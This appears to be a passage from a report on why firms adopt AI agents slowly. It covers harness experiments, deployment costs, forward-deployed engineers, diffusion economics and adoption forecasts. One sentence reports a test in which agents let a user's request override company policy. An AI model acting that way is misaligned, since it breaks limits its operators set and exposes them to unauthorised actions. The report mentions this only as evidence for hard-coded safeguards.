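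Some context exists only in people's heads. In one task from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a model has to build an agent that picks out supplier invoices a person should review. The testers never state the rule and withhold all examples of several kinds of error, so the model can learn the rule only by questioning the person who wants the agent. A company that installs an agent also has to question the people who know its rules, and their answers may change when the policy does.

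Supplying context also costs money up front. In *Context2Agent Bench*, turning a company's documents into linked notes halved the cost of handling each ticket, but the savings covered the cost of making the notes only when there were enough tickets.

### The same model in different software

The cleanest way to test the application-layer explanation is to keep the model fixed and change the software around it. (The Remote Labor Index can't provide this test because its July round changed the software and the budget along with the models.) Most such experiments change the harness, the part of the application layer that runs the model, gives it tools, returns results and errors, and controls when to retry or stop.

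*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four general harnesses, and also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their makers' own coding agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks.

| Test | Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Difference in points |
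|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 57.1% | 27.0 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 11.1 |
| ALE-CLI (professional tasks) | Claude Opus 5 | 43.5% | 54.3% | 10.8 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 49.0% | 58.5% | 9.4 |
| TUA-Bench (general computer tasks) | Claude Opus 5 | 58.2% | 68.9% | 10.7 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 61.0% | 66.4% | 5.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (programming) | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 0.9 |
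| | Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Chance inflates many of these differences, because the experiment used only 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 and counted each once per harness. Five equally good harnesses would typically show a gap of 10 to 15 points between the best and the worst through luck alone. GPT-6 Astra's 11-point gap could be chance, but Claude's 27-point gap almost certainly is not.

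The harnesses mattered most in how they handled failure. The models started nearly all repairs themselves, so their success depended heavily on whether the harness reported errors in a form they could use. PI has no time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own time limits, and it did best in PI on Terminal-Bench 4. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit without the text to insert. In one of them, Kimi had a design that passed in two other harnesses, but it had written no code when OpenHands stopped it.

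The programming test suggests otherwise. Dan and colleagues calculated that the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%, while most of the rest was random variation between runs. But two of the three models solved over 95% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could have improved their results very little. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models that had more room to improve and still found no benefit. It gave four models chains of coding requests, each building on the code left by the last, and none of three fuller harnesses raised any model's first-attempt pass rate above its rate with a very simple one.

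The effect of the harness also varies with the type of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked in different harnesses, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on a test of using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain. Harnesses can also change how a model works without changing its score much. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 3% of its answers by looking at a chart when run in one harness and 31% in another.

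Few such experiments involve office work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 retail customer-service tasks, and changing the harness changed the number of tasks that GPT-4o, an older model, completed by up to four. This is weak evidence, because repeating a run unchanged could change a result by two tasks. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to real office conditions by rebuilding 852 tasks from records of employees' work with agents. They ran 32 combinations of model and harness, but they recovered the files each task needed, so the agents did not have to find them.

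The main limit of all these experiments is that they vary how the software runs the model but leave out the parts a company struggles to supply, such as the contract, the permission and the person who answers questions. If a harness alone can shift results by about ten points, and occasionally by far more, the whole application layer probably matters more than that. Nobody has yet published an experiment that measures its effect by having one model do the same office tasks with and without a company's data, rules and permissions.

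### Who pays for the software

Building the software around a model has a high fixed cost, while the savings depend on how often the task comes up. Amazon's cloud division now lends business customers teams of five or six engineers for about 45 days at a time, according to Quartz (2026). Each team's work adds up to roughly 175 working days, or $175,000 if an engineer costs $1,000 a day (an assumed but plausible rate).

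In the earlier example, an agent that is right 95% of the time and works unchecked saves $70 per dispute. A company with 20 disputes a month would save $16,800 a year and need more than ten years to recover $175,000, even with no upkeep. A company with 2,000 disputes a month would recover it in under six weeks.

A software supplier can spread the cost over many customers if their disputes are similar enough, but they are only partly similar. For example, the matching agent in the catalogue of business agents has to allow for each customer's tolerances, custom fields and special logic. Standard products therefore cover the common part of a task and leave the rest to the customer. A large firm has thousands of small tasks like this, and many may never come up often enough to justify the cost of their own software.

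The manufacturer owns its invoices, but the supplier of its accounting system controls how other programs read and change them. Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, applies an older idea from business strategy, that when rivals can easily copy a technology, the profit goes to whoever controls the other assets needed to sell it. By this logic, the accounting supplier has good reason to build an agent for its own system but much less reason to help an agent that also works in two competitors' systems, even though resolving an invoice dispute often requires working in all three.

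AI companies have started sending their own staff, called forward-deployed engineers, to work inside customers' organisations and build the AI product into their systems. The role began at the data company Palantir, and job advertisements for it rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, according to *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026). In May 2026 OpenAI set up a separate company for this work with more than $4 billion, and about 150 engineers were due to join from a firm it was buying (OpenAI, 2026). A second purchase brought the number of engineers into the hundreds (Axios, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026). Amazon has committed $1 billion to its own teams of forward-deployed engineers.

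Anthropic's venture with three investment firms, which Fortune (2026) puts at about $1.5 billion, is for mid-sized companies. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says that community banks, regional health systems and similar organisations lack the staff to build such systems, and that the work requires close knowledge of how each business runs.

This spending is stronger evidence than a survey, because AI companies know their models well and probably wouldn't pay for so many engineers if customers could use the models as they are. But the spending also helps them sell more of their models, and services are themselves a large market. Fortune reports that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. OpenAI's engineers also redesign customers' workflows, so part of the money goes toward closing the diffusion gap.

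At least one customer, the Spanish bank BBVA, has given figures. It had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer showed its team a different design, which included agents that check other agents' work. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese article based on a Wall Street Journal report. That gain of over 20 points is larger than most of those in the harness experiments. However, BBVA is a founding partner of OpenAI's new company, and a newer model may account for part of the gain. At 80% accuracy, a firm like the one in the invoice example would still need a person to check every result.

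### Papers that blame deployment

Three papers from 2026 argue that the main obstacle lies outside the model. Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, makes the broadest claim, that leading models are now so alike that the choice between them rarely decides whether a project succeeds. Costa argues that projects fail at a "wall" of six stages: choosing a model, connecting it to company systems, governing it, redesigning the work, getting staff to use it, and turning that use into profit. If 60% of the projects that reached each stage passed it, only 4.7% would pass all six (0.6⁶), close to the 5% of organisations that Project NANDA counted as successful.

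That agreement proves little, because Costa chose illustrative rates and many other sets of rates would give a similar result. Costa also misreads NANDA's 95% as a failure rate for pilots and credits the study with a survey more than twice the size of the one it reports.

Most of Costa's other evidence comes from surveys by consultancies and research firms. Managers can see that a project stopped at the security review, but they are less likely to know whether a better model would have made the project worth continuing. The premise that models are alike also looks weaker now, given how widely their results differed on ORGWorld's simulated workdays. Two of Costa's six stages, redesigning the work and getting staff to use the system, are part of the diffusion gap.

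Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The Orchestration Gap*, are more precise about which work is hard to automate. They name five obstacles:

- The work spans at least three separate systems.
- It passes between at least three roles or organisations.
- It includes an important decision that no written procedure covers.
- It has a rule that nobody may break.
- It runs on old software that its users refuse to give up.

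Work with four or more of these needs software that coordinates the steps, handles approvals and enforces the rules. The valve dispute would often have four or more, since it involves the accounts, the warehouse and a mailbox, and somebody has to decide whether an email counted as agreement to a new price.

The best evidence from Wang, Pan and colleagues comes from American healthcare, where a doctor's office often needs an insurer's approval before a treatment. Handling a request by hand costs $3.41 and handling it electronically costs $0.05, yet only about one in five is fully electronic. They treat this as a sign that the connecting software is missing. It may be a better example of slow adoption, though, because an electronic route exists and most requests don't fully use it. Neither price depends on an AI model, so the example doesn't show whether models are good enough.

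The remaining evidence is mostly survey data. A 2025 McKinsey survey found that 23% of organisations were scaling up at least one agent system, and the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by 2027. These figures don't show why companies scale up or cancel agent projects.

*The Orchestration Gap* also gives a formula for the potential savings from automation, V = n · c · ρ, where n is the number of cases a year, c is the cost of coordinating each one, and ρ is the share of that cost that software removes. A clinic with 6,000 approval requests a year spends about $20,500 coordinating them. If software removed half of that cost, the clinic would save about $10,000 a year, enough to pay an engineer $1,000 a day for ten days. The formula leaves out the cost of building the software, which rare tasks may never repay, as the paper notes. The paper's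 conclusions are based on published data, not on a working system.

Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) argue in *Avoid Overstretching LLMs for every Enterprise Task* that companies ask too much of language models. They would use small models only to turn emails and documents into structured data, and leave facts to databases and rules to ordinary code. Their argument starts from the result that if the right answer depends on a fact missing from the input, any model that sees only the input will sometimes be wrong, however good it is. In the valve dispute, the missing fact is the contract price. A system that looks up the price and calculates the credit in code goes wrong only when the model misreads the documents.

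The proof is sound, but it compares this design with a small model that can't look anything up, and an agent that opens the contract has the missing fact too. A second proof covers calculations that a small model can't perform, but it assumes that such calculations exist. The design advice is more persuasive than the proofs. In the *HANDBOOK.md* test, agents let a request override company policy, whereas a credit limit written in code would have held however the request was worded.

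None of the three papers measures how much more work companies would automate with better software. They explain how missing software could limit a capable model, but they don't show that it prevents more automation than the models' own errors do.

### Whether better models make the software unnecessary

A good objection to building much software around a model is that the next model may not need it. The history of coding agents partly supports this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected published scores on a standard programming test. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. A better model also raised scores more than a better harness did. With the same harness, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Opus 4.

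Sometimes less software works better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the web-hosting company Vercel, which raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two. In *Context2Agent Bench*, agents did better when they searched a company's files with simple commands than when they used a purpose-built search index. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4 in the lean PI, at $4.66 a task, than in DeepSeek Harness, at $19.94.

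Model developers are also trying to make their models less dependent on any one harness. DeepSeek tested a model in eight set-ups and reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its abilities carried over well. DeepSeek has an interest in that result, and the evidence from other models is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* found a 9.5-point difference between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5, although different teams with different budgets had built those harnesses. The newer Claude Opus 5 lost 27 points in the lean harness that suited GPT-6 Astra best. A company that upgrades or switches its model may therefore have to change its harness too.

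The objection applies mainly to software that makes up for a model's weaknesses, such as reminders to plan, fixed sequences of steps and repeated attempts, and much less to software that gives the model something only the company has. However capable it becomes, a model can't know that the valves cost $45 under the contract unless it can read the contract, and it can't issue a credit without access to the accounts. The log helps the company's auditors and the spending limit protects its money, so both will remain useful even if models stop making mistakes. Better models may still make all this software cheaper to build, because they can write much of the code themselves.

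Whether a company should build software depends partly on how long the software will last, which the company can't always tell in advance. If it saves $70 per dispute and again needs no upkeep, software that costs $175,000 and lasts five years pays for itself at 500 disputes a year. If the next model makes it obsolete after one year, the company needs 2,500 disputes in that year. A company with 1,000 disputes a year should build the software if it expects five years of use and wait if it expects one. From outside, a company that waits for this reason is hard to distinguish from one that is slow to adopt.

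## How technologies spread through firms

Since the 1950s economists have tried to explain why some firms take up a useful invention years after others. A late firm may be slow, or it may have worked out that the invention would lose it money. Economists first studied the question closely among American farmers deciding whether to buy a new kind of corn seed.

### Hybrid corn

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing specially selected parent lines. It yields about 15 to 20% more than the older varieties, and farmers began planting it on a large scale in the early 1930s. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, measured the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and district. In almost every area the share rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a limit. Such an S-curve has a standard formula, the logistic:

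s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the share at time t, K is the ceiling and r is the speed. The midpoint m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest.

Farmers in some areas started planting hybrid corn much earlier than others. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Southern farmers started later because they had little to buy. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, partly because growing seasons differ, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where they could sell the most seed. In the terms used for AI, the South had an application-layer gap, because the method existed but nobody had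 turned it into a product for that region.

Once good seed was on sale, farmers who gained more from it adopted it faster. The percentage gain was about the same everywhere, so good land gained more bushels per acre. A gain of 15 to 20% adds 7.5 to 10 bushels to a 50-bushel acre but only 3 to 4 bushels to a 20-bushel acre. Griliches adds that farmers doubted the new seed at first, and that large differences are noticed sooner than small ones. As a rule of thumb in statistics, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many trials.

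The final share of corn land planted with hybrids also depended on profit. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota they had levelled off at 30 to 60%. Yields there were low and erratic, and many farmers would have lost money on the seed. A technology can therefore stop spreading while a large share of potential users still have good reasons not to use it.

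Rural sociologists objected that education, beliefs and contact with neighbours also mattered. Griliches accepted that these factors could decide which farmer in a district adopted first, but thought they varied too little between regions to explain the large differences. He also admitted that poor farmers and poor corn land usually went together, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

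### Why firms don't all adopt at once

The logistic curve describes how hybrids spread without explaining why neighbours with similar land switched in different years. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, offered an explanation after studying twelve innovations in four industries, including diesel locomotives and machines for continuous coal mining. In his model, firms learn about an innovation from firms that already use it. If P is the share of firms that have adopted, the chance that a user meets a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P), so the share grows by

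dP/dt = r P(1 − P)

In Mansfield's model, adoption follows a logistic curve. It is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few firms are left to persuade. Mansfield found that profitability and the size of the initial investment explained most of the difference in how fast innovations spread.

The economic historian Paul David put forward a different explanation, in which every firm knows about the technology and adopts it as soon as it pays. He developed this explanation to account for the spread of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain. A reaper cost the same however much land a farmer had, so it paid only on farms above a certain acreage. In the American Midwest before the Civil War, wages rose relative to the cost of the machine, and its inventor, Cyrus McCormick, improved the design. Both changes lowered the break-even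 acreage, so reapers spread gradually to smaller farms.

David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, shows that this account can also produce a logistic curve. The model assumes that the break-even size falls at a constant rate λ a year, and that firms' sizes follow a log-logistic distribution (a common bell-like shape) whose spread depends on γ. The odds that a firm has adopted then grow at the rate γλ a year, so adoption follows a logistic curve with speed r = γλ. This happens even though every firm knows about the technology and adopts it without hesitation once it is large enough to break even. In a third model, borrowed from population genetics, firms with the cheaper method earn more and expand faster, and their share of output also follows a logistic curve.

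A good fit to an S-curve is therefore not evidence for any one cause. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) lists other models that could explain the curve, including some in which the gains shrink as more competitors adopt and others in which firms hurry to be among the first.

The same problem affects the measured speed of adoption. David points out that adding up regions that started at different times gives a flatter curve than any single region had, so the national curve makes the technology look less attractive than it was. National figures for American AI use also combine groups with different levels of adoption, since far more firms use AI in the information sector than in retail.

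### When it pays to wait

Firms may also hold back because they expect the technology to get cheaper. With Trond Olsen, David worked out when a firm should buy a machine whose price k is falling. If B is the yearly benefit of owning it and i is the interest rate, the firm should buy once

B = ik − dk/dt

The right-hand side is what the firm saves by waiting: the interest on the purchase price plus any fall in that price. The $175,000 system for invoice disputes from the earlier example saves $70 per dispute. If it lasts indefinitely and its price is steady, waiting a year at 8% interest saves $14,000, so buying it now is worthwhile for a company with more than 200 disputes a year. If the company expects the price to fall by 40% over the year, waiting saves another $70,000, and the threshold rises to 1,200 disputes. Coding agents are making such systems cheaper to build, so many companies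 with between 200 and 1,200 disputes a year may be right to put off the purchase.

Expected improvements in quality work the same way. In the earlier example, an agent saves $30 per dispute if it is right 65% of the time and $70 if it is right 95% of the time. If models improved steadily, companies with many disputes would adopt first and smaller ones later, as with the reaper. Adoption would follow an S-curve even though every firm acted promptly, and the model gap would be the real cause of the delay. The corn data have a similar problem. Griliches later described hybrids' rising relative yields and falling price as major driving forces behind their spread, so farmers who bought late got better seed than the early buyers.

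### First use and depth of use

Comparisons between AI and older technologies usually concern how long a technology took to arrive. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated from data on 15 technologies in 166 countries that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788. According to their 2008 draft, the United States adopted steam and motor ships in about 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

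Countries have come to adopt new technologies sooner after their invention. In the draft, this lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend began long before computers. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found average lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

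Some of this acceleration probably comes from how the lag is measured. The 4G data run from 2012 to 2023, so the average leaves out countries that get their first network later, which would lengthen it. The lag also depends on the chosen invention date. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years and electric cars 37, because the count starts with a solar cell from 1954 and a prototype car from 1973. AI's lag would look very long if the count started with the neural networks of the 1950s, and close to zero if it started with ChatGPT in 2022.

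Quick arrival is also a poor guide to how much people use a technology afterwards. Economists call the number of adopters the extensive margin and the amount each adopter uses the intensive margin. The two can move in opposite directions. For technologies invented before 1990, Fink and colleagues found that the adoption lag between rich and developing countries shrank for newer inventions, while the gap in how intensively they used them grew. Across all the technologies, developing countries used what they had adopted about half as intensively as rich countries did.

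Comin and Hobijn note that S-curves fit the spread of a technology poorly once the measure includes how much each firm uses it. A logistic curve levels off at a ceiling. The share of firms with electricity has a ceiling of 100%, but each firm can keep using more electricity for decades.

Individual farmers went through the same two stages. Almost none planted all their corn land with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, and in Iowa first-time buyers began planting a larger share only late in the process. The corn adoption curves measure land planted with hybrids, so a farmer who tried them on one field barely affected the curves. The Census Bureau's AI figure counts firms, so a firm that uses AI for one small task counts as much as one that uses it widely.

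AI has spread faster than earlier technologies mainly in access and first use. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers. They point out that this comparison ignores hours of use and the high price of a computer, whereas a chatbot could be free. Electricity needed power stations and wiring before anyone could use it, and factories then had to reorganise to get the full benefit. AI reached people who already had computers and internet connections.

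Depth of use has grown much more slowly. According to figures Allen collected, 31.0% of American workers used generative AI for work in late 2024, and 9.1% had used it daily in the previous week. A year later the figures were 40.7% and 12%. Daily users were 29% of all users both times. The number of people using AI at work grew by almost a third, but the typical user seems to have used it no more often than before. But daily use is only a rough measure of depth, because one large job handed to an agent can outweigh many short questions.

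### What two Census readings can predict

About 17.3% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, by the Census Bureau's new question. A logistic curve has three unknowns, K, r and m, and two readings can fix only two of them, so the forecaster has to assume the ceiling. The formula can be rearranged as

ln(s / (K − s)) = r(t − m)

With a ceiling of 90%, the left side rose from −1.44 at the first reading to −0.98 at the second, about ten and a half months later, or roughly 0.044 a month. At that rate it would reach zero, the midpoint, in another 22 months. With a ceiling of 60%, the same calculation puts the midpoint only seven months away.

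| Assumed ceiling | Speed r, per year | Midpoint | October 2027 | October 2029 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.85 | March 2026 | 31% | 38% | 40% |
| 60% | 0.62 | May 2027 | 34% | 49% | 56% |
| 90% | 0.52 | August 2028 | 35% | 58% | 75% |

All three curves pass exactly through both readings and give similar forecasts for next autumn, when the upper two will differ by only about one percentage point. The Census rate fell by 0.4 points and then rose by 0.8 in consecutive two-week periods this October, so new data will not distinguish a 60% ceiling from a 90% one before about 2028. Measurement error matters much less than the choice of ceiling. If the October reading were 0.4 points too high or too low, the midpoint of the 90% curve would move by less than two months, while lowering the ceiling to 60% moves it by 15 months.

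Griliches had an easier task than forecasters of AI use because he had 20 years of data, and by the end of that period the leading states had almost reached their ceilings. Even so, he warned that ceilings would rise as breeders produced better hybrids. Forecasters of AI use have to guess a ceiling that depends on what future models can do. For the next few months, firms' own plans are probably a better guide. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and Allen reports that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with this.

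The fitted speeds allow a rough comparison with corn. On Griliches' scale, a speed of 1.00 means that use rises from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years. The 90% curve has a speed of 0.52. At that speed, AI use would take nearly eight years to make the same rise, even though a firm can count as an AI user with far less effort than replanting a farm took.

The curve also fits the explanations equally well. In Mansfield's model, the 0.52 would come from firms learning from one another. In David's model, if γ is 1, the firm size above which AI is profitable would have been falling by about 40% a year. The Census figures fit a simple version of David's model badly in one respect, since firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nine. But headcount may be a poor measure of how much a firm gains from AI. The owner of a two-person firm who writes every letter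 and invoice may save more time with a chatbot than the owner of a nine-person firm with an office manager.

Even an accurate forecast of how many firms will start using AI would be a poor guide to how much work they will automate. Firms have probably fully automated at most 1% of work. If 75% of firms used AI in 2031 and automated as much of their work as today's users do, that share would rise only to about 3%. For it to rise further, firms that use AI would have to automate more of their work.

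### How long diffusion might take

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who in 2025 called it a "normal technology", a category in which they include electricity and the internet. They expected people to adopt AI as they had adopted those, through a long process of learning and reorganisation. They also expected its largest economic effects to take decades.

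Kapoor and colleagues have since put more emphasis on AI's potential when describing their position. In November 2026 they called advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and founded a research organisation, STABL, to study the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it changes. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, and they oppose what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks by itself. They attribute this view to many AI chief executives and link to an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

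In a February 2026 interview, which Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. He described two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. His hunch was that models as able as a "country of geniuses in a data center" were one to two years away. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after that. He said the delay could be as long as five years, although he doubted it would be.

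Amodei's orders for computing power also suggest that he believes in the delay. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to 10 billion in 2025. AI companies have to order data centres a year or two ahead. Amodei said Anthropic would go bankrupt if he ordered enough computing power for tenfold growth to continue until the end of 2027 and growth turned out to be fivefold, so he had ordered less. An executive who expected customers to adopt powerful models at once would have ordered more. Revenue is also a better measure than the Census rate of how deeply firms use AI, because it grows when existing customers use more. However, it includes spending on experiments that never replace any work, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming.

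In the interview, Patel repeated his argument that slow diffusion is an excuse. Amodei answered that any developer can easily set up Claude Code, yet individuals and start-ups adopt it many months before a large food distributor does. The large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and its leaders have to explain to managers two levels down why they are spending $50 million and how 3,000 developers will get access. Patel's own business has none of these obstacles, but he still hired people. He had tried for years to build tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, but they did "a seven-out-of-ten job" and he could not help them improve as he could an employee. A survey would count both Patel and the food distributor as having automated little, though their reasons differ.

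Amodei attributed only part of the gap to diffusion. He said that models would have to become more reliable at using computers before companies could deploy them widely. By his account, models already wrote 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he called this a weak criterion because programmers also test software, set up the machines it runs on and write documents. He put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%. Initial adoption at Anthropic was nearly complete and the company had a strong incentive to go further, yet most of the potential gain was still to come.

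Amodei and the normal-technology writers disagree mainly over whether AI can do the work of adoption. A capable agent could rewrite the old program that blocks its own installation, fill in the security forms and retrain the staff. Amodei accepts that this also takes time because somebody has to start it, saying of the old program, "I have to tell the model to do that." If that is the main limit, a delay of a few years is plausible. But if managers also have to agree on who loses authority, and customers and courts have to accept the result, better agents will shorten the process less. Both positions imply similar growth for the next year or two, so current adoption figures can't show which is right, just as they can't show whether the ceiling is 60% or 90%.

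### Outside approval

Firms shorten their own purchasing procedures when the gain is large enough. Amodei said that many large companies took shortcuts in their usual process to get Claude Code, and moved much faster than they had when buying ordinary access to Anthropic's models. This agrees with Griliches's finding that technologies spread faster where they are more profitable. Hospitals and drug companies have less freedom because they can't change their regulators' timetables, which don't shorten when a product becomes more profitable.

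Amodei gives the example of a cure invented by AI, which somebody would still have to manufacture and take through the regulatory process. He said Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, even though the emergency removed many of the usual obstacles. By contrast, health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the vaccine became available. He expects most uses of AI to spread far more easily than the polio vaccine has.

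Medicine does not always lag, however. Fink and colleagues estimate that kidney transplants took an average of 14 years to reach a country and heart surgery took 13, about the same as personal computers. Those estimates cover only 24 and 16 countries, respectively, and they measure when a treatment arrived, not how many patients received it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI for decisions about people decades after it is invented. Many organisations that predict risks in areas such as insurance and criminal justice still use simple statistical formulas with a few inputs. Safety is a main reason, because complicated models are harder to test for every situation that may arise. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, also require such tests.

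The tests take years because they need many patients. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 admissions a year and 2% of them, or 400, develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. To measure the share of cases a warning tool catches to within five percentage points, the hospital may need about 385 cases, which would take nearly a year to collect. Finding out whether the tool saves lives requires many more patients. If sepsis kills 20% of these patients and the tool would cut that to 17%, a standard trial needs about 2,600 patients with the tool and 2,600 without it. That would take one hospital 13 years, or 13 such hospitals one year. Before the trial ended, the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the regulator would have to decide how much of the evidence still applied.

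Such delays are hard to assign to one of the three gaps because nobody knows whether the tool works until the trial ends. If it does, the years of testing are part of the diffusion gap, and if it doesn't, the testing has uncovered a model gap. Epic, which sells medical-record software to hospitals, offered a sepsis tool that had looked accurate in Epic's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in practice it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Hospitals that rightly waited for an independent trial would have appeared as laggards in any adoption survey.

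## Reorganising work around the technology

Even when a tool works and a firm has approved it, buying it may cost less than reorganising work around it. The best-known example is the electric motor. American factories began installing motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until after the First World War. Paul David argued that the gains could not come until factories changed their buildings and the way they organised work.

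### Electric motors in factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built multi-storey factories to keep the machines close to the engine, and arranged the machines by how much power they needed rather than by the order of the work. The engine had to turn all the shafts even when only a few machines were running, and a fault in one shaft could stop a whole department.

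Many factory owners electrified by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and leaving everything else unchanged. This brought almost no measurable gain in productivity, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarises David's argument. The gains came from giving each machine its own small motor (unit drive). Without shafts to carry power from a central engine, a factory could be a light single-storey building, and managers could line up the machines in the order that materials moved through them.

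David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the surge in productivity after the First World War to factories designed around the electric motor. These factories raised output per worker and also saved on buildings and equipment, although firms usually have to spend more on equipment to raise output per worker. David calculated that growth in motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth between the 1910s and the 1920s.

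In 1900, two decades after Edison patented the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power and 3% of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Factory owners often had good reasons to wait. An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine would have had to write off both to switch to electricity. After the First World War, wages rose as immigration fell, which made saving labour more valuable.

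The delay was only partly a diffusion gap, because cheap small motors and engineers who knew how to lay out a factory for them took years to appear. In AI terms, these were missing parts of the application layer.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) summarises Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's (1995) definition of the term as a technology that spreads across the economy, keeps improving, and leads to complementary innovations. Steam power is another example, and it spread widely once the efficient Corliss engine was available.

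Much of the benefit depends on what users invent. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that the people who improve the technology and the people who find uses for it both tend to invest too little, because each group's work also benefits the other, which doesn't pay for it. A bank that works out how to hand its loan files to an AI agent helps the company that sells the model and the rival banks that copy the method, but it pays for the experiment alone.

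David's *Computer and Dynamo* compared computers with electric power to address a puzzle of the 1980s, when firms were spending heavily on computers but productivity was growing slowly. David suggested that firms were at the same stage as the factories that had bolted a motor to the old shafts.

### Why computers paid off more in some firms

Studies of individual firms later gave this idea better support. Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002) studied how computer use in about 300 large American firms related to staff skills and the organisation of work, including whether teams managed themselves and whether employees decided how to do their jobs. Computers, decentralised work and skilled staff tended to occur together, and computers were associated with a larger gain in output in firms that also had the other two. A likely reason is that the information computers make easily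 available is more useful when the people who receive it understand it and can act on it.

Comparisons like this have a weakness, because well-run firms may do everything well. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) partly addressed this problem by comparing workplaces in Britain owned by American, other foreign and British companies. American-owned workplaces got more output from the same amount of information technology. Their advantage was greatest in the industries, such as retail and wholesale, that had led America's productivity growth after 1995.

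They also found that computers in British workplaces became more productive after an American multinational bought the workplace, but not after a multinational from another country did. Much of the building, staff and equipment stays in place after a takeover, so the new owner's management practices are the most likely cause. American buyers might have chosen workplaces that were about to improve, but that would explain the difference only if they were better at choosing them than other foreign multinationals.

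Most of the American advantage came from tougher "people management", meaning how firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss staff, which is different from redesigning the work. For AI, the study is good evidence that firms can get very different results from the same software because of how they manage people, but weaker evidence that they need to redesign their workflows.

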